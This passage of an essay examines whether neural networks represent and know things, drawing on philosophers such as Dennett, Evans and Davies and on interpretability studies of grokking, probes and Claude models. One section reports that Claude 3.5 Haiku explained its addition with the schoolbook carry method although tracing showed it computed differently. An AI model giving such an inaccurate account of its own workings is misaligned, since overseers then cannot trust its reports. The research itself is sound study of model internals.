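There may be no hidden fact about representation for these theories to describe. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. In his view, a system has beliefs if this method is reliable and works better than calculating from its physics or design, and having beliefs involves nothing more. The stance is useful for a chess program, whose next move is very hard to calculate by hand, but adds nothing for a single edge-detecting unit, whose output we can calculate exactly. Because the stance applies to whole systems, it also gives little guidance about which internal state represents what.

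Frances Egan argued in 2014 that a scientific theory of vision describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes. On her view, saying that the mechanism represents edges is a gloss on this theory, which connects the mathematics to the task we want explained. For the edge-detecting unit, the theory would be the weighted sum and the sigmoid function, and "vertical edge" would be the gloss. A biologist studying diet could gloss the frog's detector as representing food, and one studying the retina could gloss it as representing small, dark, moving things, without disagreeing about what happens inside the frog.

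Egan's account fits the way interpretability researchers choose labels. But on this account, whether the snout unit misrepresents the boot depends on the gloss, and many researchers want the answer to be independent of it. Interventions such as ablating the unit would have the same effects under any gloss.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a system that represents nothing could acquire its first representation. Wu argues that the main theories assume part of what they need to explain. Theories like Millikan's, for instance, start with mechanisms that selection has preserved because their states guided behaviour. Wu accepts that selection itself involves no representation. But something must already have used those states to guide behaviour in the right way, and Wu thinks a system that does this already represents. Explaining that earlier use in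 the same terms raises the same question again. Wu compares this to citing genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared.

Wu thinks Egan's approach faces the same objection, because it still needs an account of what makes a system eligible for such an interpretation. But the theories may be right about what fixes the content of existing representations, and Wu doesn't claim that the origin of representation can't be explained.

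The digit network is a good test of this argument because we know its whole history. While its weights are still random, no later layer relies on any unit to detect edges, and no step of backpropagation requires a state that already has content. If Millikan or Shea is right about which states in the finished network are representations, gradient descent explains how the network acquired them. Wu would reply that describing physical states doesn't explain why they count as representations. But a theory of content is meant to explain that, and it can't do so without describing systems that represent. The argument works better against accounts that appeal to how a system "uses a state as a representation" without explaining this use.

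Wu also sets a higher standard for misrepresentation than Harding does, requiring that the failure register within the system's own organisation and not just with an observer. A trained digit network with fixed weights seems not to meet this standard, because nothing in the network marks it as a failure when noise activates the output for 5. Training does involve an error signal, but that signal depends on labels that people supplied.

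### Whether internal relations fix content

In all the theories so far, what an internal state represents depends on something outside the network's internal states, namely its inputs, its history or the people who interpret it. Perhaps the relations among a network's units could instead fix what each one stands for, much as the pattern of distances between dots on an unlabeled map may be enough to identify the cities.

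Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that classify the MNIST digits. His interest was in consciousness, since some theories imply that a conscious brain state must have its content without any outside interpreter, though he doesn't claim that his networks are conscious. He measured ambiguity as

H(I | R)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once someone has the representation R. If the relations between units fixed their content completely, this would be zero.

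Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units each, and ten output units. Lässig trained some networks in the standard way and others with dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units (here 20 per cent) at each training step. He left a third group untrained. He then shuffled the ten output units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for.

He used only a table of similarities between the output units' incoming weights. The similarity between two units was the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. He made a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose labels he knew. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the output units and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference. He also trained a separate network, a "learned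 decoder", to identify units from their similarities. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Training | Matching to the reference | Learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |

The learned decoder did much worse when it received only the target unit's similarities to the others instead of the whole pattern of similarities. With just two output units, even the matching method could do no better than chance, because the only similarity to compare is the one between them, which is the same for both.

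Lässig found relational information in the input layer too. Using only the weights, a decoder could estimate each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Its estimates accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in networks with standard training and 70 per cent in those with dropout. Dropout made the output units easier to identify but the pixels' distances harder to estimate, and Lässig doesn't know why.

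The perfect score shows that training with dropout produces nearly the same pattern of similarities each time, and that this pattern is distinctive enough to match units across networks. It doesn't show that the pattern alone determines what the units represent. The matching method needed reference networks whose labels Lässig already knew, and he assumed that the units stood for the ten digits. If ten kinds of clothing had the same pattern of similarities, the method would match them to digits too. Lässig acknowledges that he held this context fixed, but replies that it might also be recoverable from the weights, since a decoder could distinguish networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for networks trained with dropout. However, that decoder was also trained on labelled examples of both kinds.

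Philosophers also disagree about how much relations of this kind can explain. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) argues that structural representation can be interpreted in several ways, and that under each interpretation it is unclear whether the notion can do what its supporters want.

The networks with standard training classified digits almost exactly as well as the dropout networks did, but matching identified only 38 per cent of their output units. This creates a further difficulty. If these similarities fixed content, an output unit for 7 would stand for 7 less definitely in a standard network than in a dropout network, although both units had the same training targets and do the same job. A theory based on function gives both units the same content.

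## What knowing requires, and the case for tacit knowledge

Even if a hidden unit represents vertical edges, it doesn't follow that the network knows anything about them, since a map of Toronto represents the city without knowing anything about it.

"Know" also covers at least three things. A person can know how to tell edges from other patterns, know that there is an edge in front of them, or know what an edge is. Professional chick sexers, a common example in philosophy, sort day-old chicks into male and female very accurately, although many can't say what cues they use. Conversely, someone who can define an edge as a line along which brightness changes sharply may still miss a faint one.

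Know-how is the kind of knowledge the digit network most plausibly has. In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (de Sousa, 1991) gives the rule for staying on a bicycle, which is to turn the handlebars so that the curvature of your path is proportional to your angle of lean divided by the square of your speed. Cyclists act in accordance with this rule, but hardly any could state it, and nobody could learn to ride by memorising it.

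But Ryle did not count mere habit as know-how, even when it is reliable. A habitual performance copies the one before, while a skilled person keeps learning from each one. By that standard, the digit network is more like a skilled person during training and more like a creature of habit afterwards, when its weights no longer change. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in 2001 that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their view, a cyclist knows about a particular way of moving that it is a way to ride. If they are right, the network can't have know-how unless it also knows some fact.

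### Conditions for knowing that something is so

On the traditional account, a person knows that there is an edge in a picture if there is one, they believe there is, and their belief is justified. These conditions are not quite enough. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief, and trusting a clock is normally reasonable, but they are right only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963, and many philosophers have since required that the belief come from a reliable process, either in addition to justification or instead of it.

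Dretske's version, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), replaces justification with information. A person knows that there is an edge if the information that there is an edge causes them to believe it. The stopped clock carries no information about the time, so looking at it can't produce knowledge. The theory suits animals and machines because it doesn't require the knower to have reasons, though it still requires a belief. But a signal carries the information that there is an edge, in Dretske's strict sense, only if the probability of an edge is 1 given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge. An edge detector that sometimes gives false alarms meets this standard only if we can set aside the conditions that cause them as abnormal.

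### An argument that the network knows

The strongest simple argument for saying that a network knows when a feature F is present has four premises:

1. The network has a state that tracks F.
2. The network uses that state.
3. Training made the tracking reliable.
4. Reliable tracking that guides action is knowledge.

The first premise is true of the edge-detecting unit. In a less transparent network, a probe can support the first premise, but supporting the second requires an intervention.

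The third premise is incomplete unless it specifies where the tracking is reliable. A unit might be on for 90 per cent of images with an edge and off for 90 per cent of images without one. When it is on, an edge is present nine times out of ten if half of the images contain edges, but only one time in twelve if one image in a hundred does. Reliability therefore depends on the mixture of images as well as on the weights. Training can make a detector reliable for handwritten digits but leave it useless for photographs, so the premise supports at most a claim about knowledge in conditions like those of training.

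### The thermostat

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the thermostat is the standard problem case for that premise. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. At 18 degrees, the strip closes a circuit that turns on the heating. The bend tracks the temperature, the thermostat uses it to control the heating, and the manufacturer has made it reliable. If reliable tracking that guides action is knowledge, the thermostat knows that the room is cold.

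Some people accept this, including the computer scientist John McCarthy, who was willing in 1979 to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. But if a thermostat has knowledge, saying that a network knows about edges adds very little to saying that it reliably detects them and uses the result.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a cognitive system must be able to maintain many goals under a wide range of conditions, which a thermostat is too simple to do. De Sousa calls this a misdiagnosis, because the thermostat's purpose belongs entirely to its designers and users, and more complexity wouldn't change that. His criterion, which resembles Millikan's, is that a system has representations of its own only if evolution produced the relevant process because of its results. The edge-detecting cells of the eye and brain meet this criterion, unlike the thermostat.

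A trained network is an awkward case for de Sousa, because a person chose the loss but nobody chose the hidden units. He distinguishes degrees of supervision in machine learning, from a machine that receives the correct output for every input, as the digit network does, to one that has to discover its own categories. In the latter case, de Sousa says, the categories would really be the machine's own. The digit network was given its ten output categories but not the ones in its hidden layers. His criterion is also meant for representation, and it would count too many things as knowledge if we used it for that. Plants bend towards light because doing so helped their ancestors to survive, but few people would say that plants know where the light is.

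The thermostat most obviously lacks a belief. If a person believes that the room is cold, they may put on a jumper, close a window or, if they like the cold, do nothing. The effect of the belief depends on what else they believe and want, whereas the thermostat's bent strip can only close a circuit.

Adding belief may not be enough either. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, whose doctor has secretly implanted a device that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He has no idea why these thoughts occur to him and has never checked them. Lehrer concluded that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no reason to trust these thoughts. Philosophers who explain knowledge by reliability can reply that he does know the temperature, but doesn't know how he knows it. So premise 4 is false if thermostats know nothing, and a version revised to require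 reliable belief is still disputed.

### Whether a hidden state could be a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein set out four requirements for a belief. They look inside the model because offering bets, the usual way to measure a person's beliefs, makes little sense for a system that can't collect winnings. They hope to find an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

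They also reject the common argument that a language model cannot have such states because it only predicts the next word. That argument rests on a confusion between a system's goal and how the system reaches it. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans keep track of many truths as a means to that end.

**Accuracy** means that the state should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. A probe can meet this requirement by accident. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were over 80 per cent accurate on simple factual statements, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that merely correlated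 with truth in the original data.

**Coherence** requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning, including for combinations of sentences. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so a coherent model should give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracked truth.

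**Uniformity** means that the same state should mark truth in every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative statements, which is some weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, since a model could track truth using different states for different subjects, but we would find it hard to read off its beliefs.

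**Use** means that the state should affect the output as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to somebody who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. Testing this in general is hard, because a true belief helps a model deceive as well as inform.

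All four come in degrees, and the edge-detecting unit scores poorly on most of them. It can be accurate, and later layers can use it. But no state of the digit network stands for "there is no edge here" in a way that combines with other claims, as in "there is an edge here or a loop above it". The unit also covers only one pattern in one place, so there are few cases across which it could be uniform. The network uses it only to raise or lower ten outputs. The unit is therefore more like the bent strip than a belief, so the digit network probably doesn't know that an edge is present. It is even less likely to know what an edge is, which requires general beliefs, such as that edges often mark the boundaries of objects.

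A language model has a better chance, since it processes whole sentences and their negations. But even a state that met all four standards might not be knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, but chose accuracy instead because it is easier to test, so a model could meet the standards with some beliefs that are true only by luck.

### A language of a hundred sentences

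There may be a kind of knowledge that doesn't need belief in this sense. De Sousa asks whether the eye knows calculus. On David Marr's theory of vision, finding edges involves taking the second derivative of brightness across an image and finding where it crosses zero. The eye is somewhere between a falling stone, which conforms to a law without knowing it, and a cook who follows a memorised recipe and can say what it is.

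W. V. Quine held that behaviour can fit a rule, as a falling stone's does, or be guided by a rule that the person can state, and he doubted that there was anything in between. If two sets of grammatical rules allow exactly the same sentences, he saw no clear sense in which a speaker who can state neither follows one rather than the other. Yet some rules, unlike the cook's recipe, have to work without being written down anywhere. In a fable by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q" but won't conclude q until the rule that permits the step is added as a further premise. The tortoise can then make the same demand about the new premise, and so on for ever.

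In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans used a tiny language to answer Quine's doubt. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one of each, so there are a hundred sentences. One theory has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, such as "'Fa' means that John is bald." The other has twenty axioms, one for each word, such as "'a' stands for John" and "'F' means bald," plus a rule that a sentence is true if the named thing has the property. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences.

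A speaker's understanding can still be organised by words or by whole sentences. If an injury leaves the speaker unable to understand "Fa" and the nine other sentences that contain "a", a single state was probably responsible for all ten. If the speaker loses "Fa" alone, the states were separate. Learning gives similar evidence. If a speaker's understanding is organised by words, someone who works out a new name from one or two sentences should immediately understand it with all the other predicates.

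Martin Davies turned this into a general criterion. A system tacitly knows a theory only if, wherever two of the theory's derivations share a step, the corresponding processes in the system share a cause. In the twenty-axiom theory, the derivations for "Fa" and "Ga" both use the axiom for "a", so a single state must help explain how the speaker understands both sentences. The axiom need not be written anywhere in the system, but the shared cause must play the same role in the speaker's understanding as the axiom plays in the derivations. Hearing the same sound "a" in both sentences isn't enough, because a speaker with a hundred separate rules would hear it too.

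Davies's criterion gives a definite meaning to the claim that a network tacitly knows what an edge is. A digit network with separate edge detectors in sixteen places would be like the speaker with a hundred rules, since damage to one detector would leave the others working. In a convolutional network, changing one shared filter changes the response to edges everywhere. The convolutional network is therefore a better candidate for tacit knowledge of a general fact about edges, although an engineer built in the sharing and the fact is a limited one.

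In *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989), Davies doubted that neural networks could strictly meet his criterion. A network typically spreads its processing over many units and uses a slightly different combination of them for each input. No single part therefore corresponds to one step of a derivation, and it is only approximately true that the network tacitly knows the theory. He thought this would be a problem for such networks as models of the mind if human thought was strictly systematic. At the time, nobody could inspect a large enough range of networks to see how good the approximation was.

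### Addition on a circle

One of the most thoroughly analysed networks does arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from 0 after 112. The network saw 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

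A lookup table with 12,769 entries would give the same answers. It corresponds to Evans's theory with a separate axiom for every sentence. The alternative is a theory with one axiom for each of the 113 numbers and a rule for combining them. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network's axioms place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number t has the position

(cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/113

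so that neighbouring numbers are k/113 of a turn apart. The network then combines the positions of a and b by means of identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. An answer off by one in either direction scores about −2. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1.

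The researchers had good evidence that these shared parts produce the network's answers. Ten directions in the hidden layer, two for each frequency, carry the cosines and sines of the sum. Removing them raised the loss from less than a millionth to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss. A lookup table has no small set of parts responsible for every sum, and deleting the entry for 7 + 5 affects no other entry.

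Training provided an even better comparison, because the network's mechanism changed while it kept giving the same answers to the same sums. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples and made no use of the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, its loss on those examples stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage. Quine's doubt seems misplaced here, because the two ways of adding respond differently when researchers intervene.

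### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Later work has kept the shared parts but changed the account of how they combine. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the layer of ReLU units computes its part of the result. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks don't add angles at all. These networks average the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle, and then find which slice of the circle the point lies in, as if it were a piece of pepperoni on a pizza. The score on each circle becomes

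|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is a weakness because two numbers opposite each other on the circle average to its centre, whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one such network, which added numbers up to 58, to a single circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

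It is now uncertain whether any ordinary network uses the original "clock" method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clocks and pizzas as versions of one more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one all the groups share. The groups are only approximate, because 113 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

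Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the ReLU units of the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs for a given frequency formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this, because its networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. The results may be compatible, since that measure uses the network's final scores and not its first hidden layer. The 2026 paper also shows that a good fit to the clock formula is weak evidence of a clock, because the formula accounts for 81 per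 cent of the variation in the scores of an artificial pizza.

The parts of the account that have survived are the most important ones for Davies's criterion. In every version, the network assigns positions to numbers and uses one procedure for all sums, so the network comes much closer to the theory with 113 axioms than a lookup table does. It is less clear which combining rule the network tacitly knows. The claim that it knows that angles add depends on the clock account, which is now in doubt.

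Davies's reservation is also well founded. Only 433 of the 512 hidden units in the first network closely followed a single frequency, and each ReLU unit contributes to some sums and not to others. In a pizza network, no single circle gives the right answer for every sum, so the network combines several circles whose errors offset one another. The causes roughly mirror the derivation, with exceptions in individual units. It seems reasonable to treat tacit knowledge as a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief, particularly as human brains may not meet the strict version either.

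Researchers can also miss shared causes by analyzing a network in the wrong way. Networks that multiply numbers in the same wrap-around arithmetic seemed to use every frequency, with no readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. With seven numbers, every non-zero number is a power of 3 once multiples of 7 are removed: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the powers, 2 + 3 = 5, and the answer is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers were ordered by their powers, the network turned out to use only a few frequencies and to be doing addition. A lookup table would not have become simpler under any natural rearrangement, so the discovery is evidence about the network, but researchers made it only once they had the right theory to test.

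### From Dallas to Austin

These small networks do nothing but arithmetic, but *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 hidden units in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It also uses them for weekdays and hours. The model could easily have had separate mechanisms for months and numbers, so this is the sort of shared cause that Davies's criterion requires.

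In the best-known test, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed them with "Austin". It could have stored this answer as a single association between Dallas and Austin. Or it could have taken two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, Austin.

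The two-step theory has the same advantage as Evans's twenty axioms. With 500 cities in 50 states and ten questions about each city's state, such as its capital or its governor, storing every answer separately takes 5,000 facts. Storing each city's state and each state's ten answers takes 500 + 500 = 1,000. In the two-step theory, ten derivations share the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and the derivations of the state capital for all Texan cities share the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

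To look for the steps, the researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's layers with a large set of latents, and traced which latents influenced which others. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents in the model itself and activated latents for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they used latents for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta".

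The rest of the prompt was unchanged and still mentioned Dallas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain why the answer became the capital of whichever state the researchers put in. The later part of the process seems to take a state as its input and produce the capital, as the second step of the derivation does. The swap even worked with places that are not American states. Latents for China led to "Beijing" and latents for the Byzantine Empire to "Constantinople". These cases needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such latents fit less naturally into a mechanism that was handling states.

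The match with the two-step theory is again imperfect. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model appears to use both the long theory and the short one at once. The swap tests the second step more thoroughly than the first. To show that "Dallas is in Texas" is a shared cause, researchers would have to alter the link between Dallas and the Texas latents and see whether the model's answers about the state's capital, governor and largest city all changed.

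## Whether a network has access to what it represents

A system can tacitly know something without being able to use it beyond the task that knowledge serves. Someone who knows in the ordinary way that Dallas is in Texas can say so, wonder whether it is true, or rely on it when booking a flight. The question of access is whether a network can use what it represents in comparable ways. Researchers raised this question in the early 1990s, when they compared neural networks with children.

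### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith drew the main distinction in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). They wrote that what a trained network has learned is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system". Training interweaves everything the network has learned about a subject in one set of weights, so no other process can pick out one part and work on it separately.

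They argued that children go further. Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, uses the term "representational redescription" for the process that she thought turns information in a system into explicit knowledge available to that system. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, retells one of her examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief", and a young child uses it correctly for both. Later the child may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but separates the two meanings. Later still, the child drops the "de" and sounds the same as at the start, but Karmiloff-Smith believed that the knowledge behind the words had changed and was open to conscious thought. If so, we can't tell from correct speech alone whether a speaker has access to the rule.

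She also held that success drives the process. A child redescribes a skill only after mastering it, whereas gradient descent changes a network little once its error is low.

When asked to draw a man who doesn't exist, a child of about five may follow the usual routine for drawing a person but leave out a leg. An older child can put an arm where a leg should be. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith took this as a sign that the routine's parts had become separate items that the child could manipulate and later put into words. They suggested that a network might achieve something similar by keeping its trained weights and making a copy without the least useful units. The copy would be easier for other processes to work on.

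Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, offers a simpler explanation. On this account, the child already had concepts of legs and arms and has now gained a process that matches them to steps in the drawing routine, so no new representation of the routine is needed. Carassa and Tirassa likewise argue that the theory is really about how a system uses its knowledge. An interpretability researcher following the original theory would look for a second representation of the same information in a more convenient format, while one following Abrahamsen would look for a new process that reads the old representation.

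McClelland describes work by his former student Andrew Lampinen that comes close to the idea. A pattern of activation specifies the weights of a second network, so the pattern describes what that network knows. Another network can transform this description, for instance by turning a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. But Lampinen set all this up himself. In 2021, McClelland thought that no existing network redescribed its own knowledge, as children do.

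### Dennett's polar bear

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith regarded human language as a product of the ability to redescribe. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, suggested that the ability to redescribe is instead a product of language. A small child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and repeats it near the stove and elsewhere, with little idea of what it means. The words become familiar before the child understands them, and so can serve as anchors in memory. Eventually the child can drop the sounds and keep the labels, and Dennett thinks these labels are our first concepts.

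He compares a label to a check mark. Someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key would benefit from marking each box after looking inside. The mark has to be distinctive, since a faint smudge could be accidental, and the searcher has to remember what the mark means.

A polar bear has no such labels. It deals expertly with many forms of snow, as a lion could not, and Dennett grants that it has a sort of concept of snow. But the bear can't consider snow in general, just as a dog can't ask itself whether cats are animals. Dennett thinks the bear is limited by having no language, rather than by lacking a word for snow. Without a language, it has no skill in separating any concept from the abilities in which it is embedded.

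The bear example illustrates the distinction well, but it is not evidence that language makes the difference. Dennett presents his account as speculation and allows that there may be inborn predispositions to internal labelling. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because Karmiloff-Smith (1986) had already given verbally encoded representations an essential role in development.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

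In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich coined the term "subdoxastic state" for a state that carries information and contributes to a person's beliefs without being a belief. Unlike beliefs, these states are cut off from general inference, and people usually can't become aware of them or report them.

Stich illustrates the second difference with an example from grammar. Suppose your brain uses a certain rule to understand sentences, and you believe that if the rule holds, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because you don't combine the stored rule with that belief when you reason. If you *believed* that the rule held, even for poor reasons, you would probably draw the conclusion at once.

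Gareth Evans made a related point using the example of a poisonous food. A rat that has learned to avoid the food shows this only by not eating it. A person who believes the food is poisonous may also warn a friend, throw it away or feed it to an enemy. Evans later developed the idea into his generality constraint, under which someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have an idea of. For example, someone who can think that an edge is vertical and has the idea of length must also be able to think that the edge is long. The digit network's edge-detecting unit can't meet this constraint because its activation doesn't combine with other claims.

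### Orientations that people cannot report

These standards lead to the same conclusion when applied to parts of a human being. Orientation-selective cells in the visual cortex encode edges that the person may know nothing about. In 2005, John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees showed people striped patterns masked so well by other patterns that nobody could say which of two ways the stripes ran. A classifier trained on brain scans of the primary visual cortex could still tell the orientations apart better than chance.

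That experiment shows only that the cortex carries the information. In 1996, Sheng He, Patrick Cavanagh and James Intriligator had already found evidence that such information can also affect what people see later. They placed a striped patch among similar patches at the edge of vision, so that people couldn't make out its orientation. Looking at it for a while still made faint stripes of the same orientation harder to see afterwards. The brain encoded the orientation, but we wouldn't say that the person knew which way the stripes ran.

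De Sousa recounts that when people attend to speech in one ear, words in the other can affect how they understand an ambiguous sentence, even though they can't report those words. If a representation in part of a person is not yet something the person knows, then a curve detector in a network is not yet knowledge the network has either. The comparison is also a reason not to dismiss networks too quickly, because a network may have access to some of its states even if many others are inaccessible.

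### Access in degrees

Access probably comes in degrees, although the examples so far suggest a sharp line. Karmiloff-Smith's theory has a middle level, at which a child can rearrange the parts of a skill but not describe them. Dienes and Perner (1999) analyse knowledge as an attitude towards a true proposition, which ascribes a property to something. A system might explicitly represent the property "vertical" but leave implicit which object is vertical, or that it knows this. Explicit knowledge of a higher aspect requires explicit knowledge of the lower ones, so these aspects form a partial hierarchy.

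Even well-embedded skills can partly carry over to other tasks. Dennett notes that a trained pianist will probably find an organ's pedals easier than a beginner does, although the training involved only the hands. Rats that learn a maze learn roughly how to get to the food, not just a series of leg movements. It is therefore more useful to ask which operations can use a state than whether the system has access to it. In language models, researchers have mainly tested two kinds of operation: reporting a state and using it in further reasoning.

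### How Claude adds and how it explains its adding

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel pathways. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but they found no sign that the model had used it. The model probably learned the explanation from the many descriptions of addition in its training text. It could not report the pathways it had used, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could reason about them either.

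This is one example, and the traced pathways only approximate the model's processing. People also do badly at this kind of question. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), compare the result with human introspection, which works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking. People often invent reasons for choices they didn't make, and a visual illusion can change what they say about an object's size without changing how they reach for it. A false account of how a result was produced is also weak evidence about access to the result itself, and in this case Claude could report the 95 correctly.

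### Facts that a probe finds and the model does not state

Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three open-weight language models could express about facts with what a probe could extract from them. They scored a model's knowledge of a question as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A question with three acceptable phrasings of the right answer and four wrong answers has twelve pairs. If the right answer scores higher in nine of them, K is 0.75.

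The external version of K uses only the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer. The internal version uses a linear probe trained on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. Internal scores were on average 40 per cent higher in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

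The probe may do better because it sees each candidate answer while the model has to come up with one, much as people can recognise a name they can't recall. But in one of the external measures, the model only had to judge whether a given candidate was correct, so difficulty in recalling can't explain the whole gap. A more serious concern is that the probe, which was trained on labelled answers, may have learned to combine clues that the model never combines, although a linear probe is less able to do this than a more powerful one.

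The researchers called this "hidden knowledge". In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, it is at most knowledge "in the system", because only a classifier outside the model had access to it. The information wasn't available for the model to report, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could use it in reasoning.

### Injected concepts

Testing whether a model's report depends on its internal state is difficult if nobody knows what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this by inserting a known state into the model. He recorded the model's activations for a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

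In one case Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. Adding a direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, so it could write the word first and then infer that something was odd. An answer therefore counted as a success only if the model named the concept after stating that it had detected a thought.

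Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually did not detect an injection that was too weak, and one that was too strong made its answers incoherent.

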